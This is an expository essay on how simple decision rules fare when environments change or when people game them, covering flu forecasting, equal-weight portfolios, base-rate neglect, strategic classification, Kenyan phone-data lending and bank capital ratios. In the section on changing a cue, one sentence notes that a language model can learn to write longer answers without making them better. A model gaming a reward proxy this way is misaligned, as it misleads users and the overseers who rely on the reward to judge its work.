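Castle agrees that Flu Trends adapted badly but does not accept that complex models must do so. She cites a 2009 study by Doornik, which found that searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped to forecast flu, and that it matters whether flu is unusually common for the time of year. A forecaster who uses only last week's figure ignores both. She adds that a highly complex method won the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods. A forecast that always equals the old average never adapts, though it is about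 as simple as a forecast can be.

Castle and Katsikopoulos's group also disagree about whether stricter selection would have helped. Castle recommends keeping only predictors that pass an extremely strict statistical test. If 10,000 useless predictors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, only one will pass on average. Katsikopoulos's group replies that Google cut 50 million search terms to 45 and still failed. This does not refute Castle, because she distinguishes overfitting from failures caused by later events. A strict test can remove terms that matched flu by accident, but not terms that tracked real winter flu for years and then failed when an epidemic came in summer.

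### Dividing money equally

Equal division goes further than recency and uses no past values. Rabbi Isaac bar Aha recommended it in about the fourth century, advising people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. The standard modern alternative is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952. The investor estimates each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how the returns of different assets move together, then calculates the best balance between return and risk.

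DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal versus naive diversification*, tested 14 versions of this approach on seven data sets, and none was consistently better than equal division. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. *1/N* (2006), a draft of the paper, gives monthly Sharpe ratios for a portfolio of American industry sectors. Optimisation scored 0.38 when the researchers fitted it to the whole period in hindsight, but only 0.08 when they used earlier data to invest in later months. Equal division scored 0.19.

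An example from the draft shows how optimisation can go so wrong. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a 0.99 correlation. The best choice is to put half the money in each. But if the investor estimates the first return as 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money in the first asset, financed by a 535% short position in the second. Because the assets seem almost interchangeable, the formula treats the one-point difference as an opportunity for nearly riskless profit.

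To use basic mean-variance optimisation, an investor with 25 assets must estimate 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that this method would need more than 3,000 months of data to do better than equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, list high unpredictability, a small learning sample and a large number of assets as the conditions that favour equal division.

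The figure of 6,000 months of data has become a popular argument for simple rules. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes Gigerenzer's remark that investors could switch to the complex method in the year 2500, provided that the same stocks and the stock market still exist. Collins finds that the underlying research is less clear-cut. The figure applies to the basic form of optimisation with 50 assets, and to investors who estimate expected returns from past returns alone. DeMiguel and colleagues found that errors in these expected returns did far more damage than errors in the correlations. An investor who can forecast returns better, or who ignores expected returns and only tries to reduce risk, would not need 500 years of data.

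In the draft, the best-performing optimiser was a method of the second kind that minimised risk and did not allow short selling. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six data sets for which the draft gives figures, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results are also weaker evidence about change than they may seem. The 3,000-month calculation assumes that expected returns and correlations stay the same, so equal division would beat basic optimisation even in a stable market. Its advantage comes from its low variance, which also helps tallying in small samples. Change strengthens the case for equal division indirectly, because a market is unlikely to stay the same for the 250 years an investor would need to learn about it.

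### Later tests of equal division

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023, which include the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic. Again no method beat equal division on every data set and measure. But the optimisers did better than before. With 120 months of data for each estimate, they had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal division in 19 of 72 comparisons, against 5 in the original study. Equal division was significantly better in another 19 comparisons.

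Gelmini and Uberti think the optimisers gained from more volatile markets. DeMiguel and colleagues had predicted this, because choosing weights carefully helps more when the assets' own risks differ more from the market's. If Gelmini and Uberti are right, turbulence helped the complex methods, which counts against the view that unstable conditions always favour simple rules. But a market can be turbulent without a lasting change in how its assets relate to one another, and the unstable-world principle is more plausible for lasting changes.

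The same study varied how much past data the optimisers used. The optimisers had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than equal division in 8 of 72 comparisons with 60 months of data, in 19 with 120 months, and in 24 when the researchers kept all the earlier data and added each new month. Old data were more useful than harmful here, even though they came from different market conditions. These investors mostly needed larger samples, unlike a forecaster of swine flu, who needed to disregard data from previous winters.

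Comparisons with newer methods are also mixed. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (2025) used machine learning to predict the returns of 500 large American companies from 1983 to 2021. Mean-variance portfolios based on the predictions had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.15, compared with 0.69 for equal division. But the machine-learning portfolios lost as much as 68% of their value at their worst, while the equal ones lost 54%. A more cautious version, which allowed for uncertainty in the predictions, reached a ratio of 1.22 and never lost more than 28%. In this case, the remedy for unreliable estimates was therefore a more complex method.

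In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), 11 of 15 combinations of method and goal had higher Sharpe ratios than equal division from November 2023 to April 2024, and 10 of 15 did over a longer period starting in October 2021. These counts are weak evidence because the first period lasted only six months and all 15 portfolios faced the same market conditions.

*Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026) found that optimised portfolios ended with more money than equal division for companies in both the NASDAQ index and the S&P 500, but equal division suffered smaller losses along the way. The optimised portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios for the NASDAQ companies, while equal division had the higher ratio for the S&P 500 companies. The better method therefore depended on the market and on whether the investor cared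 more about wealth or risk.

### Ignoring how common an outcome is

A rule can also survive change by leaving out the quantity that changes. The base rate of an outcome is how common it is overall. Psychologists have often found that people neglect base rates when they have information about a particular case, and have usually called this an error. In 1991 Gigerenzer introduced an example in which neglecting the base rate seems sensible. Parents must decide whether their child should play by the river or in the forest. Nobody had seen a crocodile in the river for years, but yesterday one attacked somebody there. The long safe record should not reassure them, because the number of crocodiles may have changed.

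Todd and Goodie examined this idea with a simulation in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*. In each run, a simulated learner made 10,000 predictions, each time seeing one of two cues and predicting which of two events would happen. The base rate and the cue's accuracy each changed to a new random value at a fixed interval, between every 10 and every 5,000 events. Each had six possible intervals, which made 36 environments. The learners had to estimate both quantities from experience, and older events gradually lost weight in their memory.

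Todd and Goodie compared a Bayesian strategy that combines the cue and the base rate with strategies that use only one of the two. They also tried a simple neural network and a compromise strategy that relies on the cue but adjusts its estimate slightly towards the base rate. The table shows the share of correct predictions. In the second column, base rates change at least ten times as often as cue accuracy, and in the third the reverse is true.

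| Strategy | All environments | Base rates change faster | Cue accuracy changes faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Cue with small adjustment | 69% | 73% | 66% |
| Neural network | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Cue only | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Base rate only | 66% | 59% | 72% |

Where base rates changed faster, learners who ignored them lost only two percentage points. We calculate that if everyone had known the current base rates, a Bayesian would have been right 83% of the time on average with the random values in this simulation, and someone who used only the cue 75%, so knowing the base rate is worth about eight points. Most of that gain disappeared in the simulation because the learners' estimates of the base rate were usually out of date.

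Longer memories nearly always made the learners less accurate, by mixing old conditions with current ones. The investors, by contrast, gained from more data.

Todd and Goodie think that base rates usually change more often than cue accuracies outside the laboratory. The number of measles cases varies by year and place, but red spots remain a good sign of measles. Experiments by Goodie and Fantino suggest that people expect this pattern for some cues and not for others. Participants neglected base rates when they used the colour of one rectangle to predict the colour of the next, but not when the cue was a vertical or horizontal line, which has no natural connection with a colour. After many trials with the colour cues, participants began to take the base rates into account.

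If the doctor with the feverish patients diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever and in nobody else, the diagnosis is right for 88% of patients in January and 90% in July, although flu is twenty times as common in January. The diagnosis "nobody has flu" is right for only 80% in January but 99% in July. The fever rule therefore copes much better with the change of season, but in July it is much less accurate than taking the base rate into account. Todd and Goodie drew their base rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so base rates as extreme as July's 1% were uncommon in their simulation, and they say that more extreme values still need to be tested.

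### Playing against unknown opponents

An environment can also vary because it contains other people with their own goals. In 2003 the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules would go wrong there, because detecting a liar is a different problem from catching a ball. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig tested part of this claim in 2020 with a computer tournament, which Hertwig and colleagues describe. Ten strategies played one another in randomly generated games in which both players act at the same time and meet only once.

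One strategy was to play a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, which is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Another was a heuristic called Level-1, which ignores the opponent's payoffs and picks the action with the highest average payoff across the opponent's possible actions.

Suppose the owner of a food truck must choose between the station and the beach without knowing where a rival will go. The station brings in £60 if the rival goes elsewhere and £40 if the rival comes too. The beach brings in £90 if the rival goes elsewhere and nothing if the rival comes too. An owner using Level-1 compares the average payoffs, £50 for the station and £45 for the beach, and picks the station. If the rival faces the same payoffs, the game has two equilibria in which one truck goes to the station and the other to the beach, and game theory alone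 does not determine which truck should go where. But if both owners use Level-1, they both go to the station and earn £40 each, although either could have earned £90 by going to the beach while the other stayed at the station.

Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of actions from 2 to 20, how much the players' interests conflicted, and the share of payoffs hidden from the players, from none to 80%. This gave 969 environments. Averaged over all of them, Level-1 outperformed the Nash strategy on three measures: average payoff against all ten strategies, payoff against the worst opponent among them, and rank across every possible mix of opponents. When the researchers hid payoffs, Level-1 also changed its choices less often than the Nash strategy did.

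The choice of opponents partly explains this result. A Nash strategy is guaranteed to be the best reply only to opponents who play the same equilibrium, and most of the ten strategies did not. But the choice was realistic, since people in experiments rarely play the equilibrium in such one-off games. The tournament therefore shows that a heuristic can work against many kinds of opponent even when the player doesn't know which kind they face. It did not include opponents who learn which heuristic a player uses and exploit it, or test the detection of lies, which was Sterelny's own example.

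### Matching the rule to the change

Simplicity protected these rules in different ways, each of which works only against certain changes. A forecaster who uses the recency heuristic replaces old information quickly. An investor who divides money equally has no estimates that could become outdated, and a doctor who goes by fever alone does not need to know how common flu is this month.

| What changes or is unknown | Simple rule that can cope | When the rule does badly |
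|---|---|---|
| The average level jumps and stays there | Recency | Steady growth, or small jumps among large random variation |
| Which asset will do best | Equal division | Large differences between assets that investors can predict |
| How common the outcome is | Deciding by the cue alone | Very rare outcomes, or a cue whose accuracy changes |
| How an opponent will play | Level-1 | Opponents who can predict the player's choice |

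Some simple rules have none of these protections. The students' rule of picking familiar shares depends on a single link between fame and returns, and the Sahm rule uses a threshold taken from past expansions. Neither rule adjusts if the link no longer holds or the threshold is no longer right. The number of cues or calculations in a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether it will survive a change.

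The unstable-world principle is best read as a rough tendency. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Sherden that fits it. Economists forecast very stable quantities, such as government spending, better than simple rules did. Simple rules were better for volatile quantities, such as interest rates, and the two were about equal for quantities of intermediate stability. But methods that use a lot of information can also adapt quickly, as Castle argues, and the cautious machine-learning portfolios show that such methods can guard against their own errors.

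A person who chooses a simple rule for its robustness also has to guess correctly what will change. Todd and Goodie's cue-only learners did nearly as well as the Bayesian strategy when base rates were less stable than cue accuracy, but much worse when cue accuracy was less stable. A person who knows which quantity is unstable can ignore it with little loss, but without that knowledge there is good reason to track both.

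## When relying on a rule changes what its cues mean

Flu becomes more or less common regardless of which rule doctors use to diagnose it, but other environments change because people rely on a rule. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Someone who always picks the case with the highest value on a cue may end up with cases unlike any they have tested. People who know that others judge them by a cue may change it. And a rule that works for one person may fail once everyone follows it.

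### Choosing extreme values

Suppose a diner notices that local restaurants with longer menus serve better food, perhaps because they employ more cooks. Local menus list 10 to 30 dishes, and in this range the quality of the food, in points, equals the number of dishes. Above 30, quality falls by one point for each additional dish because the kitchen has to rely on frozen food. A menu of 50 dishes then means a quality of only 10 points.

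The diner moves to a city where 2% of restaurants offer more than 30 dishes. In a test on random pairs of restaurants, the cue would still look excellent, because in 96% of pairs neither menu is that long (0.98² is 0.96). But the diner sorts all the restaurants by menu length and goes to the one with the longest menu. The chance that this menu has more than 30 dishes is about 10% with five restaurants, 64% with 50, and 98% with 200. The restaurants have not changed, but the diner now applies the cue to the longest menus in the city, whereas the test covered mostly ordinary ones.

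*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law to that between interpolation and extrapolation. If high scores are partly luck, a person can estimate from ordinary cases how much to discount them. The diner can't estimate the needed correction from ordinary cases, because no record of menus with 10 to 30 dishes would show that quality starts to fall at 31.

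A diner who follows Simon's advice to settle for a good-enough option is safer. Suppose another 18% of the city's restaurants have 25 to 30 dishes. If the diner takes the first restaurant they find with at least 25 dishes, it will have more than 30 only one time in ten, however many restaurants there are.

### Changing a cue without changing the outcome

The owner of a small restaurant might hear of the diner's rule and add ten dishes to the menu. The food would not improve, because the long menus and the good food both came from having more cooks. This is the causal variant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives an example with the same structure. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, but learning to write longer answers does not in itself make a model's answers better.

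When the cue does cause the outcome, people who change the cue do no harm. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives the example of an exam that leads students to study. They study for the grade, but they still learn something.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem about economic policy, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimated from past data how households and firms had reacted to taxes or inflation, then used the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas objected that these reactions depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy would change the reactions by changing those expectations.

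The same thing can happen to a shoe shop. It normally sells 100 pairs a week, but sold 150 in each week when it cut prices without warning. The owner concludes that a price cut brings in 50 extra sales and announces a sale for the first week of every month. But the estimate was correct only for surprise sales. Customers now wait for the announced sale, so the shop sells 210 pairs that week and 70 in each of the other three, or 420 a month instead of the 450 the owner expected.

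Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and expectations, which should be more stable than their past reactions. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2021) doubt that this is possible in finance. They argue that beliefs about the economy keep adapting, so there may be few stable quantities for any model to estimate.

### A threshold that people can see

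Moritz Hardt and colleagues modeled the problem as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2015). One player, the Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each person based on their features. The other player, the Contestant, knows the rule and can change the features with some effort or expense. The Contestant gains from a change if acceptance is worth more than the effort or expense. The Jury wants to accept exactly those people who deserve it based on their original features.

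Suppose a lender has found that people who make at least 60 phone calls a month repay their loans and that nobody else does. Each month 100 people apply. One normally makes 1 call a month, another makes 2, and so on up to 100. A loan is worth 145 shillings to each of them, and an extra call costs 10 shillings and doesn't make them any more able to repay. If the lender publishes the threshold, anyone up to 14 calls short of it gains by making the extra calls. The 14 people who normally make 46 to 59 calls now make 60, and the lender's accuracy falls from 100% to 86%.

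The lender may respond by fitting the rule to the new records. These show 15 people with exactly 60 calls, only one of whom repays, so the lender raises the threshold to 61. The next month's applicants adjust to that, and the lender raises it again. The process stops at a threshold of 67. Of the 15 people with exactly 67 calls, eight repay and seven do not, so a higher threshold would make the rule worse on the records. The lender continues to misjudge seven applicants in every hundred.

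A lender who anticipates the applicants' reaction can do better by setting the threshold at 74. The 14 people who normally make 60 to 73 calls then make enough extra calls to reach it, while nobody who normally makes fewer than 60 finds that worthwhile. The lender's accuracy returns to 100%, but those 14 people, who deserved loans anyway, spend a total of 1,050 shillings on needless calls.

This solution works only if everyone has the same costs. Suppose another 100 people apply, again one for each number of calls. Each extra call costs them 20 shillings, so they will make at most seven. A threshold of 74 now shuts out seven of them who would have repaid. A threshold of 67 admits everyone in this group who would repay, but also seven people in the first group who would not. Any threshold in between also leads to the wrong decision for seven of the 200.

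Hardt and colleagues proved that, with many features and arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. They also found an efficient method for one natural class of costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for the more modest aim of finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve.

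A rule that ignores how people will respond to it can become little better than guessing. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a rule that did not allow for gaming was right 81% of the time before people could respond to it and about 54% afterwards, when guessing would have scored 50%. Rules that anticipated the response came close to the original accuracy on every data set. But real people, unlike the simulated ones, may not know exactly how to respond.

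### Paying people by how they use their phones

Digital lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to based partly on records of how applicants use their phones. According to a 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ran a field experiment to find out how much damage such gaming does and whether a lender can prevent it. Their app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of how 1,557 participants in Nairobi used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions about them. For example, a participant might earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they had a high income.

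In some weeks the researchers paid people just for uploading their data, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks they paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers used this to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. For the same incentive, the number of texts people sent changed 49 times as much as the number of people they called in working hours.

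The researchers then built two kinds of rule, each with no more than three cues. The standard rule best fitted people's normal behaviour. The robust rule also took into account how people would respond to it. To identify people with high incomes, the standard rule added about 0.6 shillings for each call a person made and deducted 0.4 for each text they sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.1, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

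In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and showed only some of them its formula, along with a calculator in the app. One formula, quoted in the 2026 online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) across all the characteristics, which included income, intelligence and marital status. The error is the gap between what a person received and what they would have received if the app's information about them had been accurate.

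| Rule | Normal behaviour | Paid, rule secret | Paid, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was only 9.3% larger than that of the standard rule kept secret. But the standard rule was slightly more accurate on normal behaviour, so a lender who compared the two on past records would have chosen the rule that was easier to game.

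The difference between the disclosed rules is statistically significant for all the characteristics together but not for income alone. The rules were also weak before any gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error for income by only about 1%. When a rule adds so little accuracy, even mild gaming can make it worse than no rule.

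Keeping the rule secret gave some protection. When people did not know the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. But participants had only a week for each challenge, while the swindler with the SIM cards had months. Regularly refitting the rule does not reliably solve the problem either. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting with data from the experiment, the refitted rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse again.

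### Everyone at the same site

A rule can also stop working because too many people follow it, even when nobody tries to game it. Suppose 100 villagers pick berries at two sites. Site A has 60 baskets of berries and site B has 40, and the people at each site share the berries equally. If half the villagers go to each site, those at A get 1.2 baskets each and those at B get 0.8, so a villager does better by following the rule "go to the more productive site". Once 60 people go to A, everyone gets one basket and the rule no longer gives an advantage. If all 100 follow it, they get 0.6 baskets each, and the 40 baskets at B go unpicked.

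Site A is still more productive, so the cue would pass a check of its validity, but it no longer indicates where one more person will do well.

In *Attractivity Weighting*, Thorn and Schurz use foraging as an example of a task where take-the-best performs poorly if many people use it. Foragers who all judge sites by past productivity go to the same site and get a poor average return. Thorn and Schurz expect similar results when people choose a career, a route to work or a market to enter.

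Thorn and Schurz trace the problem to following a single favourite cue. If ten forecasters are each right except when somebody copies them, a person who always copies one of them is always wrong, even though the other nine are right every time. They propose dividing a person's choices among the most successful cues instead. In the berry example, each villager could go to A with a probability of 60%, so 60 people would go there on average.

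A complex formula that sent everyone to A would do just as badly, so the failure here is not due to simplicity. Crowding was also Ortmann's explanation for the failure of the share-picking strategy.

### Are simple rules easier to game?

One reason to expect people to game simple rules more easily is that a rule with a single cue makes it obvious what to change. The Kenyan experiment did not compare simple rules with complex ones, because none of the rules in its final stage had more than three cues. It did show that some cues are easier to change than others: participants found it easier to change the number of texts they sent than how much that number varied from day to day.

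Bank regulation offers a better comparison. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, so regulators require banks to have enough of it. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so it treats all assets alike, as tallying treats all cues alike. The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. The table shows a bank with £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, with government bonds counted at 0% of their value, mortgages at 50% and business loans at 100%.

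| Assets (£ billion) | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bonds, 30 mortgages, 20 business loans | 4% | 11.4% |
| 50 bonds, 50 mortgages | 4% | 16% |
| 30 mortgages, 70 business loans | 4% | 4.7% |

If only the leverage ratio matters, the bank can replace its bonds with riskier and more profitable business loans, as in the last row, without changing the ratio. If only the risk-weighted ratio matters, the bank can replace its business loans with mortgages to people who are unlikely to repay, as in the second row, and it will look safer.

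Regulators have struggled with the second problem since the first international agreement, Basel I, in 1988. Basel I was 30 pages long and had only five risk weights. According to a 2013 speech by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, published by the BIS, critics thought its coarse weights let banks move risk into categories with low weights. Regulators responded by allowing banks to calculate weights with their own models.

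Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, argue that this made matters worse. The agreement had grown to 347 pages by 2004 and 616 by 2010, and a large bank might need to estimate several million numbers, many from only a few years of data. They think this gives banks almost unlimited scope to exploit the rules, since outsiders cannot check so many estimates. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a chart by Haldane as evidence that banks gamed the rules. It shows average risk weights at international banks falling from just over 70% to about 40% between 1994 and 2011. Because that period included the 2008 crisis, it is hard to believe the alternative explanation, that banks had bought safer assets.

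To find out which ratio gave better warning of that crisis, Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

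Among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio helped to predict which would fail, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that this may be because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which encouraged them to seek riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio had predicted well among the large international banks partly because most of their regulators did not yet use it as a target. Goodhart similarly observed that the measures of money that central banks targeted broke down most.

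But the American banks also had to meet a risk-weighted minimum, and their risk-weighted ratios still predicted failures, so targeting cannot be the whole explanation. Haldane and Madouros also suggest that risk weights work better for small banks because the risks of those banks are easier to estimate. Earlier American data do not settle the question. *Capital ratios as predictors of bank failure*, which covers 1988 to 1993, found the leverage ratio as accurate as the risk-weighted ratio over one or two years but less accurate over longer periods.

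Aikman and colleagues extended the analysis to 116 large banks, 42 of which failed, and again found that simple indicators often gave better warning than complex ones. Their finding is not independent confirmation, because Haldane and Madouros had used preliminary results from the same research. Aikman and colleagues also point out that the banks' risk-weighted ratios for 2005 and 2006 still followed Basel I, with its few broad categories. The data therefore don't show how well the banks' own models would have predicted failure.

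Aikman and colleagues used a simulation to compare simple risk weights with models that estimate risk from past data. The simple weights often protected banks from losses better than a model based on five years of data, though not for loans with the lowest credit ratings. For a typical portfolio of business loans, the model needed about 20 years of data to be as safe as regulators intended. The simulation is evidence that complex rules suffer when data are scarce, but it doesn't test which rules are easier to game because, as Aikman and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out how banks respond to the rules.

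There is some direct evidence that banks adjust to a leverage ratio. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk taking and bank stability*, estimate that banks bound by the ratio increased their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5% of total assets. But a rule can be worth having even if people game it. In their model, the extra capital that the rule requires more than makes up for the extra risk, so banks become less likely to fail.

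Critics of the leverage ratio disagree about what is wrong with it. In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, a bank industry group objects that the ratio treats deposits at the central bank as being as risky as credit card loans. The group says this would not matter if the ratio were only a backstop, but the ratio clearly influences what banks do. Banks have an interest in looser rules, but the point is sound, and it also explains why a bank would swap its bonds for business loans. The Roosevelt Institute's *Why Banking Leverage Requirements Are Not Enough* (2017) objects to a proposal to replace risk weights and stress tests with a 10% leverage ratio, which it considers far too low to be enough on its own.

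According to a summary by the Investment Office, Haldane wanted regulators to keep risk weights but put the leverage ratio on an equal footing with them. Aikman and colleagues likewise recommend simple rules as a complement to complex ones. Each ratio can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. If the bank in the example needs a leverage ratio of 4% and a risk-weighted ratio of 8%, it can no longer replace all its bonds with business loans. It also can't buy unlimited amounts of bonds without more capital, as it could if it only had to meet the risk-weighted ratio. But a bank that replaces its business loans with bad mortgages still meets both requirements.

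## Noticing a change and switching rules

A natural reply to these failures is that people can use more than one heuristic. Gigerenzer and his colleagues think people have an "adaptive toolbox" of many heuristics and choose the one that fits the task. If so, the failure of take-the-best in some environment does little harm, provided the person notices it in time and knows what to use instead.

### Switching in the laboratory

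The psychologists Bröder and Schiffer tested this in 2006 with a stock-market game. Participants repeatedly tried to pick the most profitable of three companies. Each company was described by four yes-or-no cues, which participants had to uncover one at a time. Each cue value they uncovered reduced the payoff by 4%, so uncovering all 12 reduced it by 48%.

The game had two phases of 80 choices. Take-the-best earned more in one environment, while adding up the cues by weight earned more in the other. Half of the participants stayed in the same environment throughout, and the other half were moved to the opposite one for the second phase. Half of those who were moved got a hint that something had changed.

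Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, reanalysed the data by checking which of the two rules better matched each person's choices. In the first phase, 79% of people in the take-the-best environment used take-the-best, and 58% of those in the other environment used the weighted sum. The table shows how many people used the better rule in the second phase.

| Better rule in the second phase | Environment stayed the same | Environment changed |
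|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 77% | 65% |
| Weighted sum | 70% | 27% |

People who had first learned a different rule were therefore less likely to use the right one, especially if they had started with take-the-best. It is uncertain whether starting with take-the-best made switching harder, because when Bröder and Schiffer compared the choices with several more rules that combine cues, they found hardly any switching to take-the-best either. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) describes the rules that combine cues as the harder ones to give up.

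The percentages also hide late switches, because they depend on which rule matched most of a person's 80 choices. Someone who changed rules after 50 choices would probably count as not having changed. Rieskamp also looked at blocks of 20 choices and found that the group that had started with take-the-best slowly moved away from it, but take-the-best still matched their choices better than the weighted sum did in every block.

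According to Bröder and Newell, the hint made only a marginal difference, and so did giving people a similar but different task. People also took much longer over their first 10 to 20 choices than over later ones, but they did not slow down again when the environment changed, even if they had received the hint. Bröder and Schiffer concluded that people think about which rule to use when a task is new, then apply that rule by routine.

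A weak incentive may have contributed, since all three shares could pay well and a person using the wrong rule often lost little. But people can also be slow to switch when the feedback is clearly bad. In *Has The World Changed?*, participants learned to prefer one of four card decks, and many kept choosing that deck after the payoffs changed, despite negative feedback. Watching another person who mostly chose correctly reduced this tendency.

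*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* found that people adapt less well to a rise in a risky option's rewards than to a fall. A likely reason is that early disappointments discourage them from choosing the option, so they seldom find out that it has improved.

People are much better at adapting to a task they have not met before. Bröder and Newell compared 11 experimental conditions in which the task was new, and the share of people using take-the-best closely tracked its payoff relative to a weighted sum (a correlation of 0.83). The effort seems to lie in choosing the rule rather than applying it. In an environment where take-the-best had a slight advantage, 60% of participants used it, but only 26% did when they also had to count how often the number nine occurred in a stream of digits. The extra task had apparently kept them from working out which rule had the higher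 payoff. It had not pushed them towards a simpler rule, since they mostly used rules that combine more cues.

### How fast could anyone notice?

Some delay in noticing a change is unavoidable, because a rule that still works also makes mistakes. Suppose a rule has been right 80% of the time and its accuracy falls to 60%. Each miss is twice as likely if the rule has got worse as if it hasn't (0.4/0.2), but each hit is only three-quarters as likely (0.6/0.8). A person who initially thinks a change is 100 times less likely than no change will typically need 40 to 50 more uses before the evidence makes the two equally likely, even with perfect memory and arithmetic.

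A rule that people use every day can therefore fail for more than a month before they have good reason to doubt it from its results alone. The Keys to the White House are used once every four years, so 40 uses would take 160 years. People who know why a cue works can do better by watching for events that would make it fail, such as a gym opening next to a restaurant.

### Why a successful rule is hard to give up

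In 2006 Rieskamp and Otto proposed a model of how people choose between rules, called strategy selection learning. A person has an expectancy for each rule, a positive number that reflects how well the rule has paid. The chance of using a rule is its share of the total:

probability of using rule i = expectancy of rule i / sum of all expectancies

After each decision, the person adds the payoff to the expectancy of the rule they used. The other expectancies stay as they were.

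Suppose that after a long good run, take-the-best has an expectancy of 800 and the weighted sum has 200, so the person uses take-the-best 80% of the time. Then the environment changes, and take-the-best earns nothing while the weighted sum earns 10 points per use. The weighted sum needs 60 uses to reach 800, but at first the person uses it in only one decision out of five, so getting there takes about 170 decisions on average.

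In the model, people are slow to switch because they seldom try the rule that has become better and because the old rule's past payoffs still count. The longer the old rule did well, the more those payoffs delay the switch.

Rieskamp also used the model to explain an earlier experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people made 180 choices between shares. A correct choice earned 7 pence, and each of the six cues cost 1 penny. Buying all the cues therefore left at most 1 penny per choice, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. People who had calculated this would have bought very few cues from the start. Yet by Rieskamp's estimate, the average participant began with a slight preference for the weighted sum over take-the-best (59% to 41%), and take-the-best matched their choices better only after practice.

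The model predicted even slower switching than people showed in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment. With Rieskamp's estimates, participants who had started with take-the-best would have needed about 100 choices beyond the end of the experiment before they became more likely to use the weighted sum. Rieskamp then tried a version with forgetting, in which all expectancies shrink by an average of 7% per decision, so a payoff loses about half its influence in ten decisions. This version matched the gradual switching better, but after a penalty for its extra parameter, it was the better model for only 30 of the 120 participants.

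The experiment does not settle whether people stop monitoring a familiar rule, as Bröder and Schiffer thought, or keep learning slowly, as Rieskamp thinks. The gradual movement between blocks favours slow learning. The unchanged decision times suggest that few people paused to reconsider their rule, but this fits both explanations, since people can learn slowly from payoffs without pausing to reconsider.

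### Learning when each rule works

In Rieskamp and Otto's model, a person learns which rule works best on average. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *Model-Based Strategy Selection Learning*, propose that people instead learn to predict, from the features of each problem, how accurate each rule will be and how long it will take. In their model, people then choose the rule with the best balance of speed and accuracy.

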